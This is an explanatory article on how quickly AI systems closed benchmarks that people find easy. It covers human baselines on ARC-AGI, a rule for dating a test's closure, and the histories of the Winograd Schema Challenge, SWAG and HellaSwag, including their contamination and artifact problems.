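# How quickly AI closed tests built around tasks easy for humans

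## Tests that people find easy, and how to date their closure

A human-easy test is a set of questions that most people answer correctly without special training, and that researchers built because AI systems at the time got them wrong. Since 2011, researchers have made such tests from pronoun puzzles, unfinished sentences, everyday physical and social questions, coloured grids, small video games and simple pictures. Many better-known AI tests instead require school or professional knowledge that takes a person years to acquire.

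Here is an invented example: A man fills a bucket that has a large hole in the bottom and carries it up three flights of stairs. At the top, is most of the water in the bucket or on the stairs? A child can answer this without studying. The wording gives a program little help, because in ordinary text people who carry buckets of water upstairs usually arrive with the water. A program that relies on which words tend to occur together will therefore tend to answer "the bucket". Changing "bottom" to "handle" reverses the right answer, and the much-quoted sentence about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase uses the same kind of one-word change.

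ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, prefers tasks that people find easy because the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence, which makes human ability the natural yardstick. If a developer loads a system with knowledge about one task, a high score mostly measures the developer's cleverness. A task that needs only knowledge that everybody already has compares people and machines more fairly. When it launched the second version of its puzzles, ARC Prize (2025) added that easy tasks expose gaps that do not close on their own as models get bigger. Researchers can check this claim test by test.

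Some test makers define the goal of the field in terms of these tests. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an interview about the ARC puzzles, artificial general intelligence arrives when nobody can think up problems that humans can do and AI cannot. On that view, solving a single test proves little. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a test of choosing the right ending to a passage, distinguishes solving a dataset from solving the underlying task, which is solved only when nobody can build a new version that machines still fail. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) likewise describes the target as a "residual gap" that moves as systems improve, so that new versions have to follow.

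The makers of these tests keep questions because current systems fail them, and some use adversarial filtering, in which they discard questions that a chosen model answers easily. This selection almost guarantees a very low first score, so that score is weak evidence of how far AI systems are from matching people on the task.

### Whose score counts as human

A test's human baseline is the score people got when they were measured on it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, counted 146 with a human baseline and 305 without. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI tests, gives full marks for a human baseline only if the test's makers also explain how they obtained it, and asks them to say whether the people were average or expert. The baseline can change a good deal depending on how it was measured and who took the test.

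*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), the forerunner of HellaSwag, reported four human scores on 100 of its questions. One crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks online, scored 82.8%. Three workers together scored 85%, and five scored 88% by majority vote. The "expert", who was the paper's first author, scored 85.0%. Voting helps because people make mistakes on different questions, so the others can outvote one person's mistake. A system that scored 84% would beat the individual worker but still trail the group of five.

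Human scores on pronoun puzzles show a similar spread. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) found that the majority vote of five crowd workers scored 95.9%, while an earlier study of closely related items found 92.1% for the average worker. Linguistics PhD students had also earlier outscored Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers at judging whether sentences are grammatical, by 4.9 points on a correlation scale. Nangia and Bowman are right to call their baseline conservative, because their workers saw 20 practice examples per task, while the models they were compared with had trained on as many as 393,000.

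Selecting who takes the test can also raise the human score. For *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tasks, the makers trained crowd workers, kept those who scored at or above the median in training, and took a majority vote of five. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues found little consistency among SuperGLUE's human baselines. On most tasks, people had answered only a small sample of the questions given to the systems, in one case 3%. Some baselines used votes and others used averages. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the researchers suspect that the low-paid workers did not try very hard, which would mean that some "superhuman" systems outscored people who were not doing their best.

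The grid puzzles have the widest range. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) gave the public puzzles of the first version to 1,729 crowd workers, about ten per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested 407 members of the public in person on the second version. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, later used that paper's charts to estimate the average participant's score on one of the hidden sets.

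| Puzzles | What counts as the human score | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Average person, one attempt | 47.8% | LeGris and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Average person, up to three attempts | 64.2% | LeGris and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | At least one person solved it in three attempts | 98.8% | LeGris and colleagues |
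| ARC-AGI-1, private set | Two individual testers | 97% and 98% | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved it | 100% | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Share of attempts that succeeded, by task | 75% | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Share of attempted test grids solved | 66% | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Average participant, estimated | 53% or lower | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |

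The 100% figure is true by construction, because ARC Prize dropped every evaluation task that fewer than two people had solved. It does not mean that any one person solved every task. It is good evidence that people can solve the tasks, but poor evidence of what a typical person scores. The forum estimate is also weak because it assumes that nine or ten people tried each task. On these figures, a system that scored 62% on ARC-AGI-2 would be past the estimated average participant, but four points short of the 66% baseline and 38 points short of the 100% baseline.

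*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes comparing an AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. The reported result would be the share of those people the system beats. This avoids the choice between an average and a committee, but none of the older tests used this standard.

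The choice of baseline still matters now that models often lead. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The best model got 94.5%. The human majority vote got 86.2% and the better half of the people averaged 78.5%, yet the best single person got 95.7%. (People had to learn a short typology before they began, so this is not quite a human-easy test.)

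### How a system learns, and what it may have seen

In pretraining, its first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict how millions of sentences continue. Anything it learns at this stage about everyday things, such as leaking buckets, comes from making those predictions. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. For the tests described here, these are usually the test's own training questions with the answers attached. In HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues report that BERT, a pretrained language model Google released in 2018, beat the best earlier system on the older SWAG test after fine-tuning on 64 examples. It needed about 16,000 examples, more practice than a person gets, to come near the human score.

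In few-shot prompting, the user leaves the model unchanged and puts a few solved examples before the new question in the prompt, the text that the model receives. For example, three questions about leaking cups and torn bags, with answers, might come before the question about the bucket. Researchers call a test with no examples zero-shot.

Test-time reasoning is computation that a system does after it has received the question. The system usually writes out long working, or samples many attempts and picks one. Asked about the bucket, a model might first write that water drains through a hole and that three flights take a while to climb, and only then answer. *ARC-AGI-3* traces the approach to chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers introduced in 2022, and to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Two related methods are used mainly on grid puzzles. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights (the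 numbers it learned in training) on the examples in a single puzzle, and program search looks for a short program that reproduces those examples.

All of these can raise a score legitimately. Contamination, which means that test questions or near copies of them are in the model's training data, inflates it. If the bucket question and its answer had been on a popular web page for years, a correct reply would be weak evidence of ability. Contamination is hard to prove from outside, but it sometimes leaves traces. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the ARC Prize Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its working, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material, but not necessarily on the hidden puzzles, because the public ones use the same code.

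Test makers defend themselves by holding questions back. ARC Prize sorts its puzzles into three sets:

- **Public:** anyone can download the tasks, and developers may train on them.
- **Semi-private:** ARC Prize does not publish the tasks but sends them to commercial models for scoring, under agreements that the companies will not keep the data. The "semi" admits that some may leak anyway.
- **Private:** only a few trusted parties have access, and the tasks serve for competitions.

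ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks have probably become too familiar. Even a private set can become a weaker test without anyone copying a question, because entrants learn a little about what works from each score. Chollet and colleagues estimate that four competitions on the same 100 private tasks produced about 10,000 scores.

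It is uncertain how much keeping a test private delays its closure. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 public language tests with 4 private ones and found no meaningful difference in how closely the top models' scores clustered. With only four private tests, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

### The dating rule

A test counts as closed on the date of the first reported AI score that is above its human baseline or no more than five percentage points below it. The five-point margin is a convention that allows for chance in both scores and for questions with a wrong official answer. Declerck and colleagues found several such questions in standard tests. The margin is generous for high baselines, since a system can make twice as many mistakes as people who score 95% and still qualify. Baselines differ so much between tests that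 a closure date means little without its baseline.

Each test gets two closure dates. The first is when any system closed the test, including one that specialists fine-tuned for that test alone. The second is when a general model closed it without training on the test's own examples, though it may have seen a few in its prompt. Results that Declerck and colleagues collected in 2023 show why both dates are needed. On COPA, a two-choice test of cause and effect, the best fine-tuned system scored 99.4%, against a human baseline of 100%, while ChatGPT scored 58.0% zero-shot, not far above guessing. The ChatGPT figure is long out of date, but at the time COPA could fairly be called solved for fine-tuned systems and barely started for general models. The second date is less certain, because contamination can put test examples in a model's training data without anyone intending it.

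Closure differs from saturation, the more common term. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation without reference to human performance, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of their 60 tests showed high or very high saturation. A test can close and still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The leading models can also have similar scores that are far below human level, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

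Even with an agreed baseline, a small test gives a blurred date. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A score of p on n right-or-wrong questions then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on 273 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 273), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 86.4% to 93.6%. If people score 95%, the closure line is 90% and the system has just closed the test, but it might well score only 87% on the larger pool. A system from the year before that scored 88% would have missed the line by five or six questions. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.7 points, so nobody can tell from the totals which system would have reached the line first on the larger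 pool. Miller shows that comparing systems question by question is usually more precise, but this requires each system's answers.

Grouping questions can change the standard error. If a system always gets both questions in a twin pair right or both wrong, 273 questions carry only as much information as about 137 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 2.6 points. Pairing can also reduce the standard error. A system that ignores the word "handle" gives the same answer to both bucket questions and gets exactly one right, so its score on such pairs stays at 50% with hardly any variation.

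The human baseline also has sampling error. The 88% for five voters on SWAG came from 100 questions, which gives it a standard error of 3.2 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of voters. On the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a score of 75% has a standard error of 4 points, which is most of the five-point margin. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that the usual error bars are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so these standard errors are, if anything, too low. HellaSwag has 10,000 test questions, so the same 90% has a standard error of about 0.3 points there, and most of the doubt about the date comes from the human baseline.

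## The Winograd Schema Challenge, 2011 to 2019

A Winograd schema is a pair of almost identical sentences in which a change of one or two words changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings of each sentence, and people choose between them using what they know about how objects fit into containers.

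In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of pairs of sentences in which a small change in wording changes what a pronoun refers to. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained such a pair: councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test rewards deception, since a machine has to invent a height and parents and can dodge hard questions with jokes. Each question in Levesque's test has two possible answers, so a machine can't dodge it and anybody can mark it.

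A proper schema has to meet several conditions:

- The sentence names two parties of the same sort, such as two women or two objects, and the pronoun could grammatically refer to either.
- Replacing one "special" word with an alternate leaves a sensible sentence but reverses the answer.
- The special word must make sense for both parties. Women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant fail this condition, because pills cannot be pregnant.
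- Word association must not give the answer away. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast is a bad example, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. A delivery truck in place of the racecar repairs it. Levesque and colleagues called schemas of this kind "Google-proof".
- An untrained adult must find the answer obvious at once.

Contestants see only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun before the pronoun chooses the suitcase in both trophy sentences, so it gets "small" right and "big" wrong. A program that always picks the subject of the sentence, or the more common noun, also gets one right and one wrong. As with the bucket questions, any rule that ignores the special word has an expected score of 50%. A program can only beat that by responding to the special word, and the makers thought that responding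 correctly would take knowledge of the world.

### Writing schemas by hand

Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history whose authors include two of the test's makers, reports that he produced about three schemas an hour. The standard collection eventually reached 285 sentences. Many researchers still report scores on the first 273 to keep their results comparable with older ones.

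The makers had expected schemas to be easy to write in large numbers, but writing them proved hard because English speakers follow rules about pronouns that go well beyond grammar. Suppose a text mentions Barbara, who has two sons, then Ann, who has no children, and continues "Her children are in elementary school." Only Barbara has children, but readers take "her" to mean Ann and get confused. A schema needs two sentences that avoid such confusion and differ in only a word or two, and many promising first sentences have no usable partner. Davis gave up on a schema in which Tom's books are full of mistakes and some of "them" are quite "foolish" or "worthless", because "foolish" goes with mistakes far more often than with books. Later projects paid crowd workers to write thousands of schemas, but many didn't meet Levesque's conditions.

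The makers also saw no reason to supply training questions, since they wanted to test programs that could already understand pronouns. A hundred sentences are plenty to tell a human-level program from one that guesses, but they are much less useful for comparing weak programs. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) calculated that if ten programs guess at random on the 273 sentences, there is more than a one in three chance that at least one scores above 55%.

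### The human baseline and the 2016 contest

Most studies put people a little above 90%. According to a history by Kocijan and colleagues, crowd workers scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas, and volunteers from New York University scored 92% on 89 unpublished ones. Nangia and Bowman's higher figure is a majority vote on a related set. One study reports 86.5% for crowd workers on the 273 sentences themselves, but only in a footnote that does not explain the method. The best-supported baseline for an individual is therefore about 92%, which puts the closure line at about 87%. A baseline of 95% would put the line at 90%.

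The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy, which is 92 to 96% according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023). The only contest took place on 11 July 2016. Because schemas were scarce, the organisers began with 60 "pronoun disambiguation problems", passages from published books and articles that had an ambiguous pronoun but, unlike schemas, no paired version. The contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz), lists four contestants, while the 2022 history counts six systems, so some contestants may have entered more than one. The best system, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58%. Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used real schemas. Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018.

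### From hand-built knowledge to language models

Most of the early programs turned the sentence into a formal structure, fetched relevant facts from a database or a web search, and applied rules to both. For the trophy sentence, a program might need to extract "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase", find the rule that a thing fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small, and then match "too big" to the trophy. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 experiment in which a rule-based program solved 240 of the 285 sentences when a person supplied the structure and the facts, but 120 when software supplied them. The rules worked fairly well, but the program could not reliably turn English into something the rules could use.

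A language model skips the first two steps. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and checked which of the two sentences their models found more probable. A language model of this kind assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. Let A be the words before the pronoun, B the words after it and c the noun that replaces it. Trinh and Le compared two scores:

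full score = P(A) × P(c | A) × P(B | A, c)

partial score = P(B | A, c)

P(A) is the same for both nouns, so only P(c | A), the probability of the noun given the words before it, can make the two scores rank the nouns differently. In the trophy pair, the special word comes after the noun, so P(c | A) is higher for the same noun in both twins. The pairs were meant to make this kind of clue useless.

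Suppose that after "because" a model gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.03 and "the trophy" 0.01, and then gives "is too big" a probability of 0.001 after the suitcase and 0.002 after the trophy. The full score multiplies the two probabilities and wrongly favours the suitcase by 3 to 2. The partial score uses only the second probability and correctly favours the trophy by 2 to 1. In Trinh and Le's tests, one model got 53.8% with full scoring and 56.4% with partial scoring. Fourteen models together reached 63.7%, helped by extra training text that Trinh and Le chose because its wording overlapped with the test questions (though not with the answers).

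Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tested BERT, a model that uses the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. They blanked out the pronoun and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the two nouns the pronoun could refer to. BERT scored 61.9% without further training. Fine-tuning on about 1,300 easier pronoun questions raised the score to 71.4%, and adding 2.4 million fill-in-the-blank sentences made automatically from Wikipedia raised it to 72.5%.

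Six months later RoBERTa, Facebook's more heavily pretrained version of BERT, reached 90.1% after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a large set of crowd-written questions in the same style. *WinoGrande* (2019) reports that RoBERTa scored 83% when fine-tuned on the older pronoun questions instead. Better pretraining therefore added roughly 11 points, and the new training questions another 7.

The 2022 history collects these scores on the 273 sentences:

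| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Quan Liu's contest system: word representations trained on causes and effects | 52.8% |
| June 2018 | Fourteen language models, no fine-tuning | 63.7% |
| October 2018 | Rules applied to web search results | 57.1% |
| Early 2019 | GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
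| May 2020 | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 88.3% |

By the dating rule, a fine-tuned system closed the test in November 2019, whether the human baseline is 92% or 95%. OpenAI's GPT-3, a general model, closed it in May 2020 with a score of 88.3%, but only against the 92% baseline. The GPT-3 date is also less certain because the model's training text included some of the questions. The test had lasted more than eight years, and most of the rise in scores came in the last seventeen months.

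### Whether the winners had common sense

In their history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Douglas Hofstadter and others had warned early on that it would not be. The critics base their case mostly on how systems got their scores, and some of their arguments apply much better to the systems of 2018 than to the one that reached 90.1%.

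Trichelair and colleagues looked for schemas that were not Google-proof. They showed three people only the two nouns and the clause with the pronoun, and counted a sentence as "associative" if all three saw a strong link between the clause and one noun. In one such sentence, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than they repair trees. Of the 273 sentences, 37 (13.6%) were associative. Trinh and Le's fourteen models scored 83.8% on them and 60.6% on the rest. Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two parties in 131 sentences where the swap should reverse the answer, and the models changed their answer only 44% of the time.

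This is strong evidence against the 2018 system, but it does little to explain the 90.1% score. A program that got all 37 associative sentences right and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it scored 89.7% on the Winograd sentences. With the associative sentences excluded, it still scored 89.5%.

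Elazar and colleagues offer three other explanations for the high scores: lax scoring, artifacts, and leakage from training data. By lax scoring they mean giving credit for each sentence separately. If a system has to get both sentences in a twin pair right to earn a point, chance accuracy falls from 50% to 25% and RoBERTa's score falls from 89.7% to 79.4%.

That drop is less damaging than it looks. RoBERTa got 28 of 272 sentences wrong and failed 28 of 136 pairs, so every mistake fell in a different pair. In those 28 pairs it chose the same noun twice, as if the special word made no difference. It got both sentences right in the other 108 pairs and both wrong in none. A program that guessed would get both wrong about as often as both right, so luck can account for very few of the 108. People would also lose points under the stricter rule. Someone who gets 92.1% of sentences right could get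 as few as 84.2% of pairs right, though Elazar and colleagues report no human score on pairs.

To look for unintended clues, Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa sentences with parts missing. With both nouns deleted, the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which should be impossible to resolve. RoBERTa still got 40% of such pairs right, against 25% for guessing. When it saw only the part of the sentence that contained the pronoun, it got 34%. So the collection contains unintended clues. But in an appendix they describe a second way of fine-tuning the model, which gave the same 89.7% on the full sentences and only 30% and 22% on the damaged pairs. A model could apparently do just as well while relying much less on these clues.

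The evidence for leakage is partly circumstantial. RoBERTa solved the trophy pair even from the damaged versions, which suggests that it had memorized the sentence. Elazar and colleagues found the sentence on several websites, two of which were in a February 2019 web archive that RoBERTa's developers reportedly used for training. This is a good reason to distrust the most famous examples, but it does not show how many of the 273 sentences were in the training data. A related set, whose test questions came from an unreleased collection, offers a partial check. Google's T5 model had scored 94.5% on it by the time of the 2020 review, close to the 95.9% that Nangia and Bowman reported for people.

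Elazar and colleagues also use "leakage" for knowledge that a model picks up from fine-tuning questions. To test what models had learned from pretraining alone, they replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and had models without fine-tuning choose between, say, "large" and "small". The best model got 58% of the Winograd pairs right but only 21% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance. Their conclusion that the models were performing randomly depends on setting aside the Winograd result because of artifacts, and they acknowledge that WinoGrande's sentences may be less natural.

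In reply, Kocijan and colleagues point out that this critique concerns systems trained on labelled examples and does not cover later systems that succeeded without them. They still doubt, for a different reason, that the successful systems had common sense. A person who knows that a large object will not fit in a small container can use that fact to resolve a pronoun, follow a story or pack a van, but a fine-tuned model might be able to use it only for pronouns. They also report that systems that chose the right noun often failed to pick the correct explanation for it. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) found that models were narrow even within the task, since small changes of wording that hardly affect people changed the models' answers. These are good reasons not to treat 90% on pronouns as proof of general common sense, but the failures all come from models of 2022 or earlier and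 are weak evidence about current ones.

Researchers have since moved to other schema collections, and after WinoGrande appeared, most papers reported scores on it alone. *WinoWhat* (2025), a set of reworded WinoGrande sentences, treats the original challenge as a past benchmark that was passed in 2019, though with lasting doubts about scoring, artifacts and leakage. The nearest recent comparison is Hartmann's study of "they", in which the best model beat the human majority vote. A new score on the original 273 sentences would be hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been online for well over a decade.

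## SWAG and HellaSwag: choosing the right ending to a passage

In August 2018 Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released SWAG, a test with 113,000 questions. Each question gives the start of a passage and four ways to continue it, and the system has to pick the right one. A computer generated the wrong answers, whereas Ernest Davis wrote Winograd schemas himself, at about three an hour.

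SWAG's passages come from captions that describe consecutive moments in YouTube clips and films. Each question shows one caption and the subject of the next, followed by four endings that describe what the subject might do. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano. She might then sit on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smile at someone as the music plays, watch dancers from the crowd, or nervously set her fingers on the keys. Several of the endings mention things that go with a performance, so looking for related words isn't enough to find the right one. People choose the last ending because they know that someone usually sits down at a piano to play it.

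### Adversarial filtering, step by step

Test makers often pay people to write the wrong answers. These writers tend to leave annotation artifacts, accidental patterns that give away the answer without the intended skill. On SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs, a program that only looks at which words and short phrases occur scored 67.0%, against a baseline of 34.3%. Zellers and colleagues therefore had a language model write the wrong endings, and used adversarial filtering to weed out the ones that a machine could easily spot:

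1. The language model, which they had fine-tuned on video captions, writes 1,023 different endings for each passage. Nine of these serve as the current wrong endings, and the rest wait in reserve.
2. The procedure splits the passages at random and trains a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. The classifier scores the endings of the other 20% for how real they look. A wrong ending counts as easy if it scores lower than the real one. The procedure swaps up to two easy endings per passage for reserve endings that score higher than the ones they replace.
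4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with a fresh random split each time, until the classifier stops getting worse.
5. People check what is left.

Suppose the classifier gives the ending with the piano keys a score of 0.8 and the one with the sister and the doll 0.3. The doll ending is easy for the classifier to reject, so a reserve ending with a score of 0.6 replaces it. A person may find the new ending just as silly, but it is harder for the classifier to reject. The random splits ensure that the classifier always scores passages it did not train on, so the finished test should be hard for that kind of classifier however the questions are divided between training and testing.

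The SWAG classifier combined four small models that used the length and predictability of an ending, its vocabulary, short runs of words, and the pattern of common words with rarer ones replaced by their parts of speech. Zellers and colleagues chose these models to detect differences in style because they wanted only differences in meaning to remain. Over many rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

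For the final check, crowd workers saw the real ending alongside five machine-written ones that had passed the filter. They picked the best and second best and marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish. The real ending stayed as the right answer if a worker ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. Machine-written endings were discarded if the worker had ranked them best or called them gibberish. This check was needed because workers rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely.

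### How BERT closed SWAG in two months

The best system in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%, against 88% for the majority vote of five people. About two months after the release, BERT passed 86%, above the closure line of 83%. The New York Times ran a story under the headline "Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence." SWAG has no clear closure date for general models, because OpenAI and others tested theirs on its successor, HellaSwag.

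Trichelair and colleagues were already asking in November 2018 whether high scores on SWAG meant that a system had common sense. Zellers's group looked into it by damaging the questions. In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned and tested BERT on several altered versions of SWAG:

| What BERT had to work with | Score on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Passage and endings | 86.7% |
| Passage, and endings with their words in random order | Less than 10 points lower |
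| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

BERT kept about four-fifths of its lead over guessing when it had only the endings, without the passage needed to work out what happens next. Even when the words in those endings were also scrambled, it did slightly better than the best earlier system had done with the passage and endings intact. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly learned during fine-tuning to recognise the style of machine-written text.

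Their diagnosis is largely convincing, though the 74.8% overstates the problem a little. Some wrong endings are absurd in any passage, and rejecting them takes some knowledge of the world. When the SWAG team asked crowd workers why the right ending was better than the one the best early system had wrongly chosen, about 14% of the reasons were that the wrong ending was implausible whatever came before it. Knowledge of the world is a weaker explanation for the 60.4%, because little of an ending's meaning survives when its words are in random order. BERT was trained afresh on each damaged version, so the scores measure how much the endings give away, not how far BERT relied on those clues when it also had the passage.

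The SWAG paper had already reported that a system shown only the endings scored about 43%, well above the 25% for guessing, and warned that subtle artifacts probably remained. To find out where the artifacts came from, Zellers and colleagues ran the filtering again with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75% on endings from SWAG's original language model, however many endings the procedure swapped, but it fell below 30% on endings from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model. The older model's writing was so unlike a person's that choosing among its 1,023 attempts could not hide the difference.

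### HellaSwag's stronger generator and filter

HellaSwag, released in May 2019, used GPT to write the wrong endings and the large version of BERT to filter them. Zellers and colleagues dropped the film captions and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

They also made the texts longer, after experiments with how-to endings of different lengths. The filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, near 40% with two sentences, and near 50% with three, since a machine is more likely to make a detectable mistake in a longer text. Longer texts were also easier for people, who scored 93.5% on the two-sentence how-to endings before any human checking, but only 60% on the much shorter video captions. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences for the how-to questions, a length at which people could easily spot GPT's mistakes but BERT mostly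 could not.

Over several rounds, workers looked for machine-written caption endings that sounded realistic, and the researchers replaced them until people scored 94%. The researchers then kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 how-to questions on which workers agreed most. The downloadable version is smaller. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 39,905 training, 10,042 validation and 10,003 test questions. Half of the validation and test questions concern activities that never appear in the training questions.

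One of the caption questions describes two men in a room. One of them takes out a bench stone, puts a little lubricant on it, picks up a knife and explains how to sharpen it. Then he:

- uses a sharpener to smooth the stone with the knife;
- demonstrates cutting "the bottom" and putting a tube "on the inner and corner";
- bends down, grabs the knife and removes "the appliance";
- stops sharpening and cuts slivers off some paper to show how sharp the knife is.

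The last ending is right. A person can choose it by knowing that the stone grinds the knife, not the reverse, and that a sharp knife slices paper cleanly. BERT put nearly all of its probability on the first ending, which has the right objects in the wrong roles. It made a similar mistake on a how-to passage about blaming technology for unfinished homework. The right ending was that most people, including teachers, have had trouble with technology, but BERT chose an incoherent ending that mentions a laptop and a traffic report on a plane.

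BERT scored 47.3% on the whole test, the best result of any model in the paper. Five people voting together scored 95.6%. The human score comes from 400 questions, half of them captions and half how-to passages, so its standard error is about one percentage point. It also favours people, because HellaSwag kept the questions with the most agreement and barred workers who tended to prefer machine-written endings.

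Training on SWAG barely helped BERT on HellaSwag. A copy trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, which supports the view that it had learned SWAG's quirks. But BERT's low score on HellaSwag is also partly a product of the filter, which had removed the wrong endings that BERT could spot. Every weaker system in the paper also did badly, so the filter affected more than BERT. It was much less effective against models stronger than the one used for filtering. When Zellers and colleagues filtered how-to questions with the smaller version of BERT instead, the larger version scored 63%.

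### When HellaSwag closed

The human baseline on HellaSwag is 95.6%, so the closure line is 90.6%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) keep a public leaderboard that lists scores on the hidden test questions, with dates. The leaderboard omits an important result from 2021. The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from OpenAI's papers.

| Date | System | Training on HellaSwag questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
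| May 2019 | BERT-Large | Yes | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 85.2% |
| March 2020 | ALUM | Yes | 85.6% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, few-shot | No | 79.3% |
| March 2021 | UNICORN | Yes | 93.9% |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5, ten examples | No | 85.5% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, ten examples | No | 95.3% |

Within the first two months, RoBERTa scored 38 points higher than BERT. This was far faster than the paper's rough extrapolation, which estimated that reaching human-level scores would take 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card unless algorithms improved. The next leader, Microsoft's ALUM, added only 0.4 points in eight months.

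In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) reported the first score above the line. UNICORN is Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model, fine-tuned on several commonsense tests, including HellaSwag. It scored 93.9% in March 2021, which closed the test for fine-tuned systems 22 months after HellaSwag's release. Many readers would have missed this because UNICORN never appeared on the leaderboard. Two years later, OpenAI's table of earlier results still listed ALUM's 85.6% as the best score by a system from outside OpenAI.

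General models took longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports HellaSwag scores of 78.9% with no examples in the prompt, 78.1% with one and 79.3% with several. Examples made almost no difference, so unfamiliarity with the format was not what limited GPT-3's score. It scored 16 points below people on HellaSwag, though it came within four points of them on the original Winograd sentences.

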